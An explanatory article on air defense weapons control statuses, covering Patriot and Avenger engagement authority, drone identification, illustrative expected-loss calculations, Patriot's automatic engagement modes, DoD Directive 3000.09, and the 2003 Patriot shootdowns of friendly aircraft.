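Patriot and Avenger units use very different mixes of positive and procedural control. The U.S. Army says that Patriot units typically engage aircraft under positive control, on orders that the engagement authority sends by voice and data link. Avenger crews can also receive such orders, but they more commonly start the engagement themselves after identifying the target by eye and checking the weapons control status.

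Much of the difference comes from range and time. Patriot can reach distant aircraft, and a headquarters that sees more of the airspace can add a lot of information about them. Avenger crews rarely have time to wait for approval.

One headquarters may use both methods at once. Every air defense unit has a fire control element, the part of its staff that runs the air battle. When the workload is heavy, the element can assign one crew position to Patriot fires and another to Avenger fires. One operator may approve individual shots while the other mostly watches crews apply the weapons control status themselves.

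Avenger crews have less supervision than Patriot crews, but they can often see what they are shooting at. A Patriot crew depends on electronic identification and reports from others. NATO, however, calls visual identification "both difficult and risky" and notes that crews who aim by eye normally have little time to decide. The Army therefore wants Avenger crews to have early warning and a working airspace plan, so they know which friendly aircraft to expect.

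An Avenger crew that wrongly believes its weapons control status is weapons free may fire at an unidentified friendly aircraft without anyone else reviewing the decision. If a Patriot crew makes the same mistake while its links are working, it normally still needs an order to engage an aircraft, so someone at headquarters may catch the error. A Patriot battery that loses its links has to rely on procedural control, as an Avenger crew usually does, but its crew still cannot see the target.

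## How does a commander choose a status, and what have drones changed?

Commanders choose a weapons control status mostly by judgment. According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defending against drones, the tactical situation normally determines how much control a weapon system needs. The Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) says the related choice between centralized and decentralized control depends on the weapons, the command equipment, and what friendly and enemy aircraft are doing. When an area air defense commander delegates authority, the U.S. Air Force expects the limits to reflect the threat level and the complexity of the engagements.

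In practice, most reasons for loosening or tightening a status come down to five considerations:

| Consideration | Reason to loosen | Reason to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly air traffic | Few friendly aircraft are flying, and they keep to known routes | Many friendly aircraft are flying, some without working IFF |
| Threat | A large raid is coming, or a single leaker could do great damage | The enemy flies rarely or does little harm |
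| Air picture | Headquarters has identified nearly every friendly aircraft | Crews see many tracks that nobody can identify |
| Communications | Crews may have to act alone | Headquarters can quickly release individual targets |
| Warning time | Crews have seconds to decide | Crews have minutes to gather more evidence |

These considerations often conflict. A large enemy raid is a reason to loosen the status, but friendly fighters take off to meet it, so the most friendly aircraft may be in the air when the threat is greatest. Poor communications can also justify either a looser or a tighter status, because an isolated crew can neither get permission to fire nor learn that a flight is friendly.

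Weapons free and weapons tight differ mainly on unidentified tracks, so they would give almost the same result if headquarters could identify every track. When the air picture is poor, the choice between them affects many more aircraft, and the commander has less information to base it on.

### A rough calculation

The following calculation shows how the threat and the friendly traffic combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an official procedure.

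Let p be the probability that an unidentified track is hostile. Let H be the loss if a hostile track gets through, and F the loss if the crew hits a friend. If the crew fires, it risks hitting a friend, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, it risks letting an attacker through, so the expected loss is p × H. Ignoring the cost of the missile, firing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + H).

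For crewed aircraft, suppose F is 100 and H is 10, because losing a friendly jet and its crew is far worse than the damage one attacker is likely to do. The threshold is then 100/110, so an air defense crew should be about 91 percent sure that an aircraft is hostile before firing. For small drones, suppose F is 1 and H is still 10. The threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the crew should shoot down a drone that has a one-in-ten chance of being hostile, even though it is probably friendly.

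The chance of missing does not change these thresholds if the missile is equally likely to hit a friend or an enemy, because a less reliable missile reduces the expected harm from a mistaken shot and the expected benefit from a correct one in the same proportion.

A commander sets a status before knowing which tracks will appear, so the relevant p is the share of unidentified tracks that will turn out to be hostile. Suppose two friendly aircraft in a sector have failed transponders, and every other silent track is an enemy. With a threshold of 0.91, weapons free is the better choice only if more than 20 silent enemy aircraft are coming, since 20 out of 22 is about 0.91. Repairing one transponder lowers that number to 10. Better identification of friends therefore makes a looser status safer.

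With drones, the same method supports weapons free much sooner. Even if 100 friendly drones are flying without transponders, 10 enemy drones are enough to reach the threshold of 0.09.

The same calculation can test the hostile criteria used under weapons tight. With the numbers for crewed aircraft, a criterion is good enough only if at least 10 of every 11 aircraft that meet it are hostile. Where many friendly transponders fail, a missing IFF reply would fall far short of that threshold.

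### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious omission is the stock of missiles. Let C be the cost of a shot, including the risk that the battery will run out during a later raid. For a missile that always hits, the threshold becomes (F + C) / (F + H). In the drone example, C = 2 raises the threshold from 0.09 to 0.27. C = 12 raises it above 1, so the crew should not fire even at a drone it knows is hostile. Weapons free would still permit that shot, so a commander who wants to save missiles has to give separate instructions about which targets are worth a missile.

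The calculation also treats every track as friendly or hostile. An airliner is neither, and hitting one could kill hundreds of people. If F were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.99. A commander near a civil air route therefore has good reason to avoid weapons free even when few friendly military aircraft are flying.

Escalation is harder to quantify. Shooting down a neutral country's patrol aircraft could widen a war, and so could letting an attack on an ally's capital succeed. A battery commander sees little of either consequence, which is one reason for senior commanders and governments to set the outer limits in the rules of engagement.

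Finally, the calculation allows only two choices, firing and not firing, but a crew can also wait. Waiting is useful as long as new evidence may arrive before the target does any harm. A crew that picks up a jet 100 kilometers away can check the route with headquarters, challenge the aircraft again and watch whether it turns. The less warning the crew has, the closer its situation is to the two choices in the calculation.

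### Why small drones are hard to judge

Small drones give crews little warning. The U.S. Army says that drones are difficult to detect, track and engage because they are slow, give off little heat and reflect little radar energy, and that they may come from several directions. The smallest class normally flies below 1,200 feet at less than 100 knots. A drone flying at 100 knots covers two kilometers in about 40 seconds, and a gunner who first sees it at that distance has to identify it, check the status and fire in that time.

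A unit can detect a drone without knowing what it is. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a manual for units whose main job is not air defense, lists ground clutter, bad weather, decoys and nonmilitary aircraft among the factors planners must consider.

A small drone can also do more harm than its size suggests. The U.S. Army tells units in the path of an unidentified drone to assume that its operator has seen them and prepare for artillery or mortar fire. H in the formula must therefore include the shells that may follow an unarmed drone.

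The biggest change concerns friendly drones, many of which have no IFF and some of which are similar or identical to the enemy's. A missing IFF reply is unusual for a friendly crewed aircraft but normal for a small friendly drone, so a crew can infer almost nothing from it. Recognizing the model by eye may not help either if both sides fly it. To address this, the Army writes specific procedures for friendly drones into the airspace plan and special instructions.

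Some of these drones are cheap, but F is not always low. A friendly drone may be the only one watching an enemy position or correcting artillery fire, and losing it at the wrong moment could lead to deaths on the ground.

### A separate status for drones

A status can apply to a single type of aircraft, and the U.S. Army lets a brigade's air and missile defense staff decide whether to give drones their own status. Under the formula, it makes sense to combine weapons free for drones with weapons tight for crewed aircraft, because the thresholds for the two are so far apart.

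The Army's definitions for drones closely follow the general ones, but under weapons free, the general definition says that crews *may* engage, while the drone definition instructs them to "Engage any UAS" (unmanned aircraft system, the military term for a drone and its equipment) that is not positively identified as friendly. Read literally, this would require soldiers to shoot at most friendly drones overhead, since those drones carry nothing that could positively identify them. The Army more likely meant it as shorthand for permission.

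The status also covers small arms and machine guns, so it applies to infantry squads as well as air defense crews. This wording comes from the August 2023 edition of ATP 3-01.81. The Army reissued the manual in May 2025 for readers from brigade commanders to individual squads, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). By March 2026 the Army was revising it again, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026).

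A separate status for drones works only if crews can tell a drone from something else. If 1 in 100 of the friendly tracks that crews take for small drones is a helicopter, the average loss from hitting a friend rises from 1 to about 2, and the threshold for firing rises from 0.09 to about 0.17. At 1 in 20, the threshold is about 0.37. A few such errors remove much of the case for firing freely, so a commander has to consider how often crews confuse the two before loosening the status for drones.

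A commander can reduce this danger by restricting the looser status to a height, place or time at which no helicopters are due. The commander can also use a jammer to break a drone's radio link. A jammer is far less likely than a missile to bring down a helicopter, though it may also cut the links of friendly drones nearby.

### Why authority moves down to small units

Short-range crews are left to make engagement decisions partly because time is short and partly because, as the U.S. Army notes, their weapons are often many miles from the headquarters that commands them.

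The U.S. Air Force also wants commanders to delegate air defense authorities to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the air defense plan allow. It says theater commanders often delegate defense against small drones to the individual services. They may also pass the power to set warning conditions, weapons control statuses and fire control orders down to the tactical level. Delegation matters to the Air Force because it plans to spread its aircraft over many small bases, whose commanders may have no Army battery to call on.

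Local commanders may also know more about what is happening near them. Rodriguez reports that in the California exercise, the battery commander often had more detailed and more recent information than the division's air defense headquarters. The commander worked in the brigade's main command post, knew its plans and could move air defense vehicles as the threat changed. Rodriguez also cites a draft of the Army's main air defense manual that would typically leave engagements in divisions and brigades to the individual fire unit.

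An inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important American military installations exposed to drones, according to Air University, the Air Force's education organization. The Pentagon then gave commanders inside the United States more discretion. A memorandum signed in December 2025 replaced about ten older ones and let commanders on the ground defend their airspace against all kinds of drone threat, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet of February 2026. These commanders normally act under standing rules for the use of force or federal law, rather than under a theater commander's authority, but they too must decide in seconds what an object is.

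### Keeping track of friendly drones

If small units decide when to shoot, they need to know which friendly drones are flying. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* (Braszko and Marvel, 2025), a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes how the Army is trying to organize this. Braszko and Marvel expect each maneuver brigade to fly hundreds of drones soon. An Army commander controls the ground in an assigned area but has to request a share of the airspace above it from the joint authority that runs the theater's airspace.

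No brigade can follow hundreds of small drones one by one on radar and radio, so the Army relies mainly on procedural control. Braszko and Marvel suggest separating friendly drones by height, with less coordination for those that fly lowest:

| Type of friendly drone | Suggested height above ground | Coordination with the brigade's airspace staff |
|---|---|---|
| Very short-range | Treetop level or below | Usually none beforehand |
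| Short-range reconnaissance | Up to 300 feet | Not always required, but advisable to learn planned helicopter routes |
| Medium-range reconnaissance | Up to 1,000 feet | Required |
| Long-range reconnaissance | Usually 2,000 to 4,000 feet | Required, preferably at least 30 minutes ahead |

They also describe a standing zone for each battalion's small drones, open 24 hours a day. It runs from about three kilometers behind the front line to three kilometers beyond the battalion's objective, with a ceiling of up to 300 feet. Most short-range flights can take off inside it without a separate request. Roads and rivers make good side boundaries because drone operators can see them on their screens.

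This system lets a platoon launch a drone quickly, but it can leave everyone outside the unit unaware of a particular flight. An air defense gunner who sees a small drone at 200 feet inside the zone can infer only that it could be friendly. An enemy drone that enters the zone looks the same. Under weapons tight, an enemy drone that has done nothing hostile will probably get through. Under weapons free, friendly drones are at risk whenever they pass overhead.

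When operators of the lowest-flying drones see a helicopter, they must immediately "go to ground", which means getting the drone down, to avoid a collision. This rule might also help a gunner, since a drone that keeps flying near a friendly helicopter is more suspicious, although its operator may not have seen the helicopter.

Drones that fly higher are easier to account for. Their operators send requests through the battalion to the brigade's airspace staff, who enter approved flights in a computer system that displays the airspace plan. But according to the U.S. Army, not every brigade and battalion has this system or the other equipment that shows the air picture. Units without them depend on higher headquarters to send them usable information. Companies have no dedicated air defense staff. The authority to shoot therefore tends to move down to the people with the least information about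 friendly aircraft.

### Weighing speed against mistakes

The U.S. Army says a unit can delegate the authority to engage drones to lower levels, but must balance a quicker response against the risk of shooting down friendly drones. A second example, with invented numbers, shows what this balance depends on.

Suppose that 20 hostile and 20 friendly small drones cross a brigade's area in one night. If crews may decide for themselves, they stop 16 of the hostile drones and mistakenly shoot down 5 friendly ones. If they have to ask first, they shoot down only 1 friendly drone, but the delay lets them stop only 8 hostile ones. Using the earlier values of 10 for each attacker that gets through and 1 for each friendly drone shot down, losses total 45 when crews decide and 121 when they ask first, so letting crews decide is clearly better.

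If one of the five friendly targets had actually been a helicopter, with a loss of 100, the total loss from delegating would have been 144, and asking first would have been better. The case for delegating therefore depends more on how reliably crews avoid hitting anything with people aboard than on how many friendly drones they hit.

This favors the division of authority in the California exercise, where vehicle commanders could engage the smallest drones but had to leave airplanes to brigade headquarters. It gives less support to letting them engage helicopters, as the plan also did. Both sides fly helicopters at the low altitudes where short-range crews do most of their work. But an attack helicopter that appears briefly from behind a hill may destroy several vehicles, so H is also much higher than for a small drone, and the crew may have no time to ask permission.

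The exercise showed other problems that would make delegation riskier. Rodriguez found that the brigade's airspace cell had too few people and too little training, so the battery lent it soldiers and ended up doing much of its work. The brigade also received about 24 shoulder-fired Stinger missile systems for soldiers outside the air defense branch, but left these soldiers out of its air defense plan, and it was unclear whether they had trained and qualified on the weapon. Rodriguez also reports that soldiers outside the branch generally use counter-drone equipment improperly because they have had little training on it. These are one officer's observations, mostly from a single exercise, and Rodriguez does not report how many friendly aircraft or drones the crews would have shot down. They do suggest that training a squad to use its authority well is much harder than granting that authority.

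Operators have misidentified small objects outside exercises. On February 9, 2026, border officers in Texas used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet. Soon afterward, the Federal Aviation Administration temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The officers belonged to Customs and Border Protection, so the case is weak evidence of how military commanders use their new discretion. It is still relevant because any separate status for drones assumes that crews can recognize one.

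Drones have also killed people at poorly defended sites, as in the 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. The latest official advice is a guide for ordinary troops that a Pentagon task force published in September 2026. As Nieberg reported in *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (2026), the guide divides drone defense into detecting the drone, tracking it and identifying it as hostile or friendly, defeating it, and reporting it to higher command after the shot. The task force says the guide is no substitute for doctrine, so soldiers still have to get their status and rules of engagement from their own commanders.

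The services have not settled how to protect crewed aircraft in the same low airspace. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Releases Timely Doctrine Advisory on Airspace Control for UAS-Dominated Battlefields* (2025), open questions include how to define the coordinating altitude for drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) and which commanders should have the authority to prevent friendly fire among crewed aircraft, drones and ground fires. The Air Force wants to answer these questions within existing command structures and insists that control of the air remains a precondition for control of the ground.

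Rodriguez recommends publishing a low-altitude missile engagement zone for short-range units that move with a brigade, and a separate type of zone around fixed sites such as airfields and command posts. Pilots could then see on the airspace order where air defense crews are likely to fire, and plan around them or arrange to cross. The zones would protect the brigade's own small drones much less, because the platoons that launch them are often inside the zones with the gunners.

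## How does automatic engagement software act on a status?

A weapons control status sets the identity that a track must have before a crew may fire at it. In a battery of Patriot, the Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, software often supplies that identity. If the software wrongly labels a friendly jet hostile, the crew may fire at it under weapons tight. If it labels the jet an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on a radar's own emissions) and the jet is heading for the battery, the crew may fire in self-defense even under weapons hold. A crew can therefore shoot down a friendly aircraft while obeying its status.

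In a 1987 manual, the U.S. Army calls Patriot the first fully automated, software-driven American air defense artillery system. The crew runs it from the engagement control station, a cabin on a truck. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, describes the two main positions. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them. The tactical control assistant helps with information about the tracks and fires the missile.

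### From radar contact to launch

The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000) and the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) cover most of the sequence:

1. The radar detects an object and starts to track it.
2. The software classifies the track, which means that it estimates what kind of object is flying. It works largely from the flight profile: speed, height, direction, and angle of climb or dive.
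3. The software or a person identifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown.
4. The track has to pass the weapons control status and the other rules in force. A panel in the cabin shows the crew the current status, and the main display can show areas where particular controls apply.
5. The software ranks the hostile and threatening tracks in the order in which the battery should engage them.
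6. The system recommends an engagement or carries it out, depending on its mode.
7. After launch, the computer guides the missile close to the target, and the missile's own seeker then picks the target up. The fuse arms shortly before the intercept.

In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for a crew member to order the engagement before it launches. In automatic mode, it launches at a qualifying target unless the crew stops it. According to the Army, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. The mode affects only the decision to launch, so the software classifies and ranks tracks the same way in both.

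The crew chooses separately how tracks get their identity. The 1987 manual lists an automatic and a manual identification mode alongside the two engagement modes, which gives four combinations:

| | Semi-automatic engagement | Automatic engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A person labels the track, and a person starts the engagement | A person labels the track, and the system launches unless the crew stops it |
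| Automatic identification | The software labels the track, and a person starts the engagement | The software labels the track, and the system launches unless the crew stops it |

A battery with automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement gives its crew less control than it seems to. A soldier has to start every engagement, but may do so only because the software has changed a track's symbol from amber (unknown) to red (hostile). The soldier decides whether to shoot, but the software has already classified the track as hostile, which is the more important decision.

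A careful crew can check the label by challenging the aircraft again, looking up the track's flight history or asking headquarters. A Patriot battalion normally has separate voice circuits to its brigade for identification and engagement orders, so questions about an aircraft's identity need not compete with orders to shoot. These checks take time and happen only if someone doubts the label.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes how crews gradually went from operating Patriot to supervising it as the Army automated more of the system. Hawley considers human control effective only when soldiers are the real decision makers, which they are not if they accept the system's recommendations uncritically, even if one of them presses the button. By that test, semi-automatic mode makes human control possible but does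 not guarantee it.

The Army has revised the software repeatedly since it wrote these manuals, so current crews may have settings that the manuals do not list.

### How a wrong label changes what the status permits

Classification determines what kind of object has been detected, and identification determines whose side it is on.

For missiles, classifying the type of object nearly settles whether it is hostile. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile from the start, and a missile diving at a battery's radar is already attacking. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for one of these missiles, it therefore also misidentifies the aircraft as hostile. A crew that believes the track is a missile may then see no point in the checks that protect aircraft, such as asking whether a friendly flight is due.

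A low error rate does not solve this problem if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose 500 friendly flights pass a battery each day and the software mislabels 1 in 1,000 of them as missiles. The crew would see an average of 3.5 false missile labels a week. If the enemy also fires two missiles a week and the software recognizes both, only 2 of every 5.5 missile labels, or about 36 percent, would be correct.

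If the enemy fired 50 missiles in that week instead, about 93 percent of the missile labels would be correct. The same software with the same settings can therefore be trustworthy during a bombardment and misleading on a quiet night, and the crew would not be able to tell from the display which situation they were in.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. In the 2003 Iraq war, the logic classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft.

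### One friendly jet under three statuses

Suppose a friendly jet with a failed transponder is returning at night to an air base just behind a Patriot battery. It is 30 kilometers from the battery, flying at 250 meters per second and beginning its descent. It will pass over the battery in two minutes.

If everything works as it should, the software classifies the track as an aircraft. The jet does not answer the IFF challenge, and nobody at the battery knows of a flight due on that route, so the track stays unknown. Under weapons tight the jet does not qualify as a target, and under weapons hold the crew would need an order to fire at it. Under weapons free it does qualify, so in semi-automatic mode the system could recommend an engagement, and the officer would have perhaps a minute to ask headquarters about the track. In automatic mode the system could launch unless someone intervened.

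Now suppose the software gets the track wrong. The table shows whether the crew may fire, depending on the label.

| Label on the friendly jet | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown aircraft (the correct type) | Yes | No, unless a missing reply is itself a hostile criterion | Only if higher authority orders it |
| Hostile aircraft | Yes | Yes | Only if higher authority orders it |
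| Ballistic missile | Yes | Yes | Only if higher authority orders it, or if self-defense covers the place under threat |
| Anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | Yes | Yes | Yes, in self-defense |

Under weapons free, the silent jet is already a legitimate target, so a wrong label does not change whether it may be engaged, though it can put the jet at greater risk by moving it up the ranking. Under weapons tight, any of the three wrong labels makes the jet a permitted target when it otherwise would not be. Software errors therefore matter most under weapons tight, the normal status, which commanders rely on to protect unidentified friends.

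Weapons hold protects the jet if it is labeled a "hostile aircraft," because the battery has to wait for an order and someone at headquarters may recognize the flight. It gives much less protection if the label is "anti-radiation missile," because the crew believes that a missile is about to hit its radar and that it is entitled to fire in self-defense. Centralized control does not help either, since it also allows self-defense. A commander who moved the battery from weapons free to weapons hold to protect returning jets would have left this one exposed.

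A working transponder would improve the jet's chances under every label. Missiles do not normally answer IFF challenges, so a valid reply is strong evidence against both a missile label and a hostile one. But the transponder helps only if the battery challenges the track and the software or the crew gives the reply more weight than the flight profile. The anti-radiation missile label also leaves the crew very little time to notice a contradiction.

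Such mistakes happen more often when the designers describe each kind of missile broadly. Suppose the software labels any track that is descending and pointing at the radar as an anti-radiation missile. The returning jet fits, because the base lies behind the battery. If the software also requires a speed of at least 600 meters per second, the jet no longer fits. But a real missile slows down once its motor burns out, so the software could then miss one that arrives below that speed. In 2003 the Army was using broad criteria.

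A commander makes the same trade-off when choosing a status, but here software engineers and the officers who approve the settings make much of the choice, often long before the battle. The area air defense commander can change a status by radio, but changing a classification rule may take a new version of the software.

### Why crews let the system launch

The Army first wanted automation to deal with aircraft. According to the 1987 manual, a Patriot battalion had up to 192 missiles ready to fire, the firepower it needed against large numbers of attacking aircraft. A crew approving each shot by hand could have fallen behind such a raid. After the 1991 Gulf War, as Hawley notes, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, and it then wanted automation because crews had too little time.

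Bertuccelli gives the flight times of two Iraqi missiles: six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four minutes for the shorter-range Al Samoud. The presentation also gives rough times for the steps of an engagement:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detecting the launch | About 20 seconds |
| Checking the launch and the expected impact point, and identifying the target | 10 to 60 seconds |
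| Choosing a launcher and sending data to the missile | About 20 seconds |

Together these steps take 50 to 100 seconds. An Al Samoud would then be 80 to 190 seconds from impact, and the interceptor would still need time to climb to it. If the crew also spent a minute getting permission from headquarters, they could have as little as 20 seconds left. An Al Hussein would leave them 260 to 370 seconds, enough time to call headquarters. These are a student's estimates from open sources, and real crews may be faster or slower. On these figures, waiting for a person at every stage could make defense against the shorter-range Al Samoud impossible.

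By the same figures, a crew in automatic mode may have only about 20 seconds to stop a mistake if the system goes straight from identifying the target to choosing a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, Bertuccelli allows up to 60 seconds for checking alone. A crew supervising an automatic launch therefore has less time to decide, even though it starts with less information about why the system chose that target.

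The possible losses also favor firing. Bertuccelli compares the thousands of deaths that a missile might cause with fewer than 10 from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If F is 10 and H is 1,000, the firing threshold, F / (F + H), is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. On those numbers, a crew should engage a track with a 1 percent chance of being a missile headed for a city. Bertuccelli suggests this imbalance as one possible reason crews kept using automatic mode even though the radar sometimes showed false targets.

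The argument depends on what the missile could carry and what it could hit. Few conventional missiles kill thousands of people, and with H at 50, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. If the suspected missile is an anti-radiation missile, it mainly threatens the radar and the crew beside it, so the comparison with a city does not apply.

### Different modes for missiles and aircraft

These considerations favor automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, and Patriot crews usually divide them that way. A ballistic missile has a distinctive trajectory and nobody aboard, and friendly ones rarely fly toward the people the crew is defending. Aircraft are harder to identify by how they fly, many of them are friendly or civilian, and a headquarters with a wider air picture can often identify them if the crew has time to ask.

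Anti-radiation missiles fit neither group well. They arrive quickly, which favors automatic mode, but they also descend toward a point on the ground, like an aircraft landing on a runway behind the radar, so either mode carries a serious risk. A crew that suspects such an attack can stop transmitting, which removes the signal the missile is following but leaves the battery unable to detect anything else approaching.

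Separate modes protect aircraft only if the software classifies each track correctly. If it classifies a friendly jet as a ballistic missile, it applies the mode for ballistic missiles to that jet. Even if the crew has kept aircraft in semi-automatic mode so that an officer approves every shot, the jet would lose that protection.

An engage hold order exempts a single track from automatic launch. During a raid, an officer who doubts that a track labeled as a missile is one can use the order without slowing the defense against the other tracks.

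The order works much less well as a general safeguard for friendly aircraft, because someone has to notice the doubtful track before launch. A battery at weapons hold fires only when ordered or in self-defense, so no one has to pick out the friendly track beforehand.

### Automatic mode and autonomous operations

Automatic mode concerns the division of work between the crew and its own machine, while autonomous operations concern the crew's loss of contact with its headquarters. A battery may be in either condition, both or neither:

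| | Links to headquarters working | All links lost (autonomous operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | A crew member starts each engagement, and headquarters can approve or stop it | A crew member starts each engagement, and nobody outside can stop it |
| Automatic mode | The system launches unless the crew or headquarters stops it | The system launches unless the crew stops it |

A crew in semi-automatic mode makes every decision to fire, even when it is cut off from communications, whereas a battery in automatic mode may fire without anyone making a separate decision about each target, even when its communications are perfect.

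Friendly aircraft are in the most danger when a unit has lost its communication links and is in automatic mode, because only the crew can then correct a wrong label, and they cannot ask anyone outside for help. An isolated commander can reduce the danger by switching to semi-automatic mode, but the unit will then respond more slowly to real missiles.

### Aegis

The Navy's Aegis, which combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles, offers more settings. According to public descriptions, its crew can activate rules called "doctrine statements." Each rule defines a group of tracks by features such as speed, height, distance and IFF response, and sets how much of an engagement the system may carry out on its own. In some settings the crew starts each engagement. In the most automatic one, Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that fits the rule unless someone stops it. The crew can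 also block all launches with a separate switch.

A captain can therefore limit automatic fire to, for example, very fast, very low tracks approaching the ship. Friendly aircraft are then at risk only if they fly that way. The rule can use measured speed, altitude and course directly, without first classifying the track as something like an "anti-radiation missile." The right of self-defense also comes up more often at sea, because the ship carrying the missiles is itself a likely target.

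### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy on weapons of this kind for all the services. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed the current version in January 2023.

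The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, whose operators can step in and stop an engagement. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description. In semi-automatic mode, it resembles the directive's semi-autonomous category, in which the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A crew can therefore move the same battery from one category to the other by changing a setting.

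The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." For an air defense system, that judgment may mean choosing the place, time, mode and kinds of target, then supervising the system.

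Several other requirements are relevant to the problem of wrong labels. Developers must test a system under realistic conditions. Operators must be able to understand its displays and know how to switch its functions on and off. The system must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for input. People who use the system must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, so a weapons control status applies in both automatic and semi-automatic modes.

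Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select "materiel targets," meaning objects and not people. A Patriot battery guarding an air base against ballistic missiles clearly qualifies. Its use against crewed aircraft is less clear, since an aircraft is an object with people inside. Exempt systems skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

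On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the memorandum allows 90 days for the update and calls for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." That deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 text remains the public policy.

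The revision may change the definitions as well as the procedures. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan observes that some weapons can run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. For such a weapon, a commander's order to change the mode could matter as much as the weapon's design.

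In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could use their judgment. For air defense, the concern about testing is well founded, because operational tests revealed Patriot's classification errors before the 2003 war and the Army did not fully correct them before sending the batteries to Kuwait.

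## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the crews' displays showed an enemy missile. Between the two losses, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, apparently taking it for an Iraqi one.

Patriot's job in the 2003 war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that studied Patriot's performance, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A crew that recognized a track as an aircraft would therefore normally have had no reason to fire, whatever its status. Friendly jets were in danger mainly when they, or something near them, appeared on the display as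 a missile.

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 22 GMT, March 23 local time | March 24 or 25 | April 2 GMT, probably April 3 local time |
| Weapons control status | Weapons tight, according to one unofficial account | Unpublished | Weapons free, according to one reporter |
| Control over the battery | Nearly isolated, with only a radio relay | Unpublished | Linked to its battalion headquarters |
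| Software mode | Unclear | Unpublished | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
| Identification | Anti-radiation missile | The pilot took the Patriot radar for an enemy radar | Ballistic missile |
| Who decided | The battery's crew | The F-16 pilot | An officer at battalion headquarters, who may not have meant to fire |

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force jet with a pilot and a navigator aboard, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, puts the loss at 23:48 GMT on March 22, or 02:48 on March 23 in Kuwait. Many later accounts use the local date.

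The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defense, hitting the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killing both airmen instantly.

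The Army had based its broad criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF equipment did not respond, probably because it had lost power. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any challenge during the mission. Some power failures gave no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to use the procedures for aircraft without IFF. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off.

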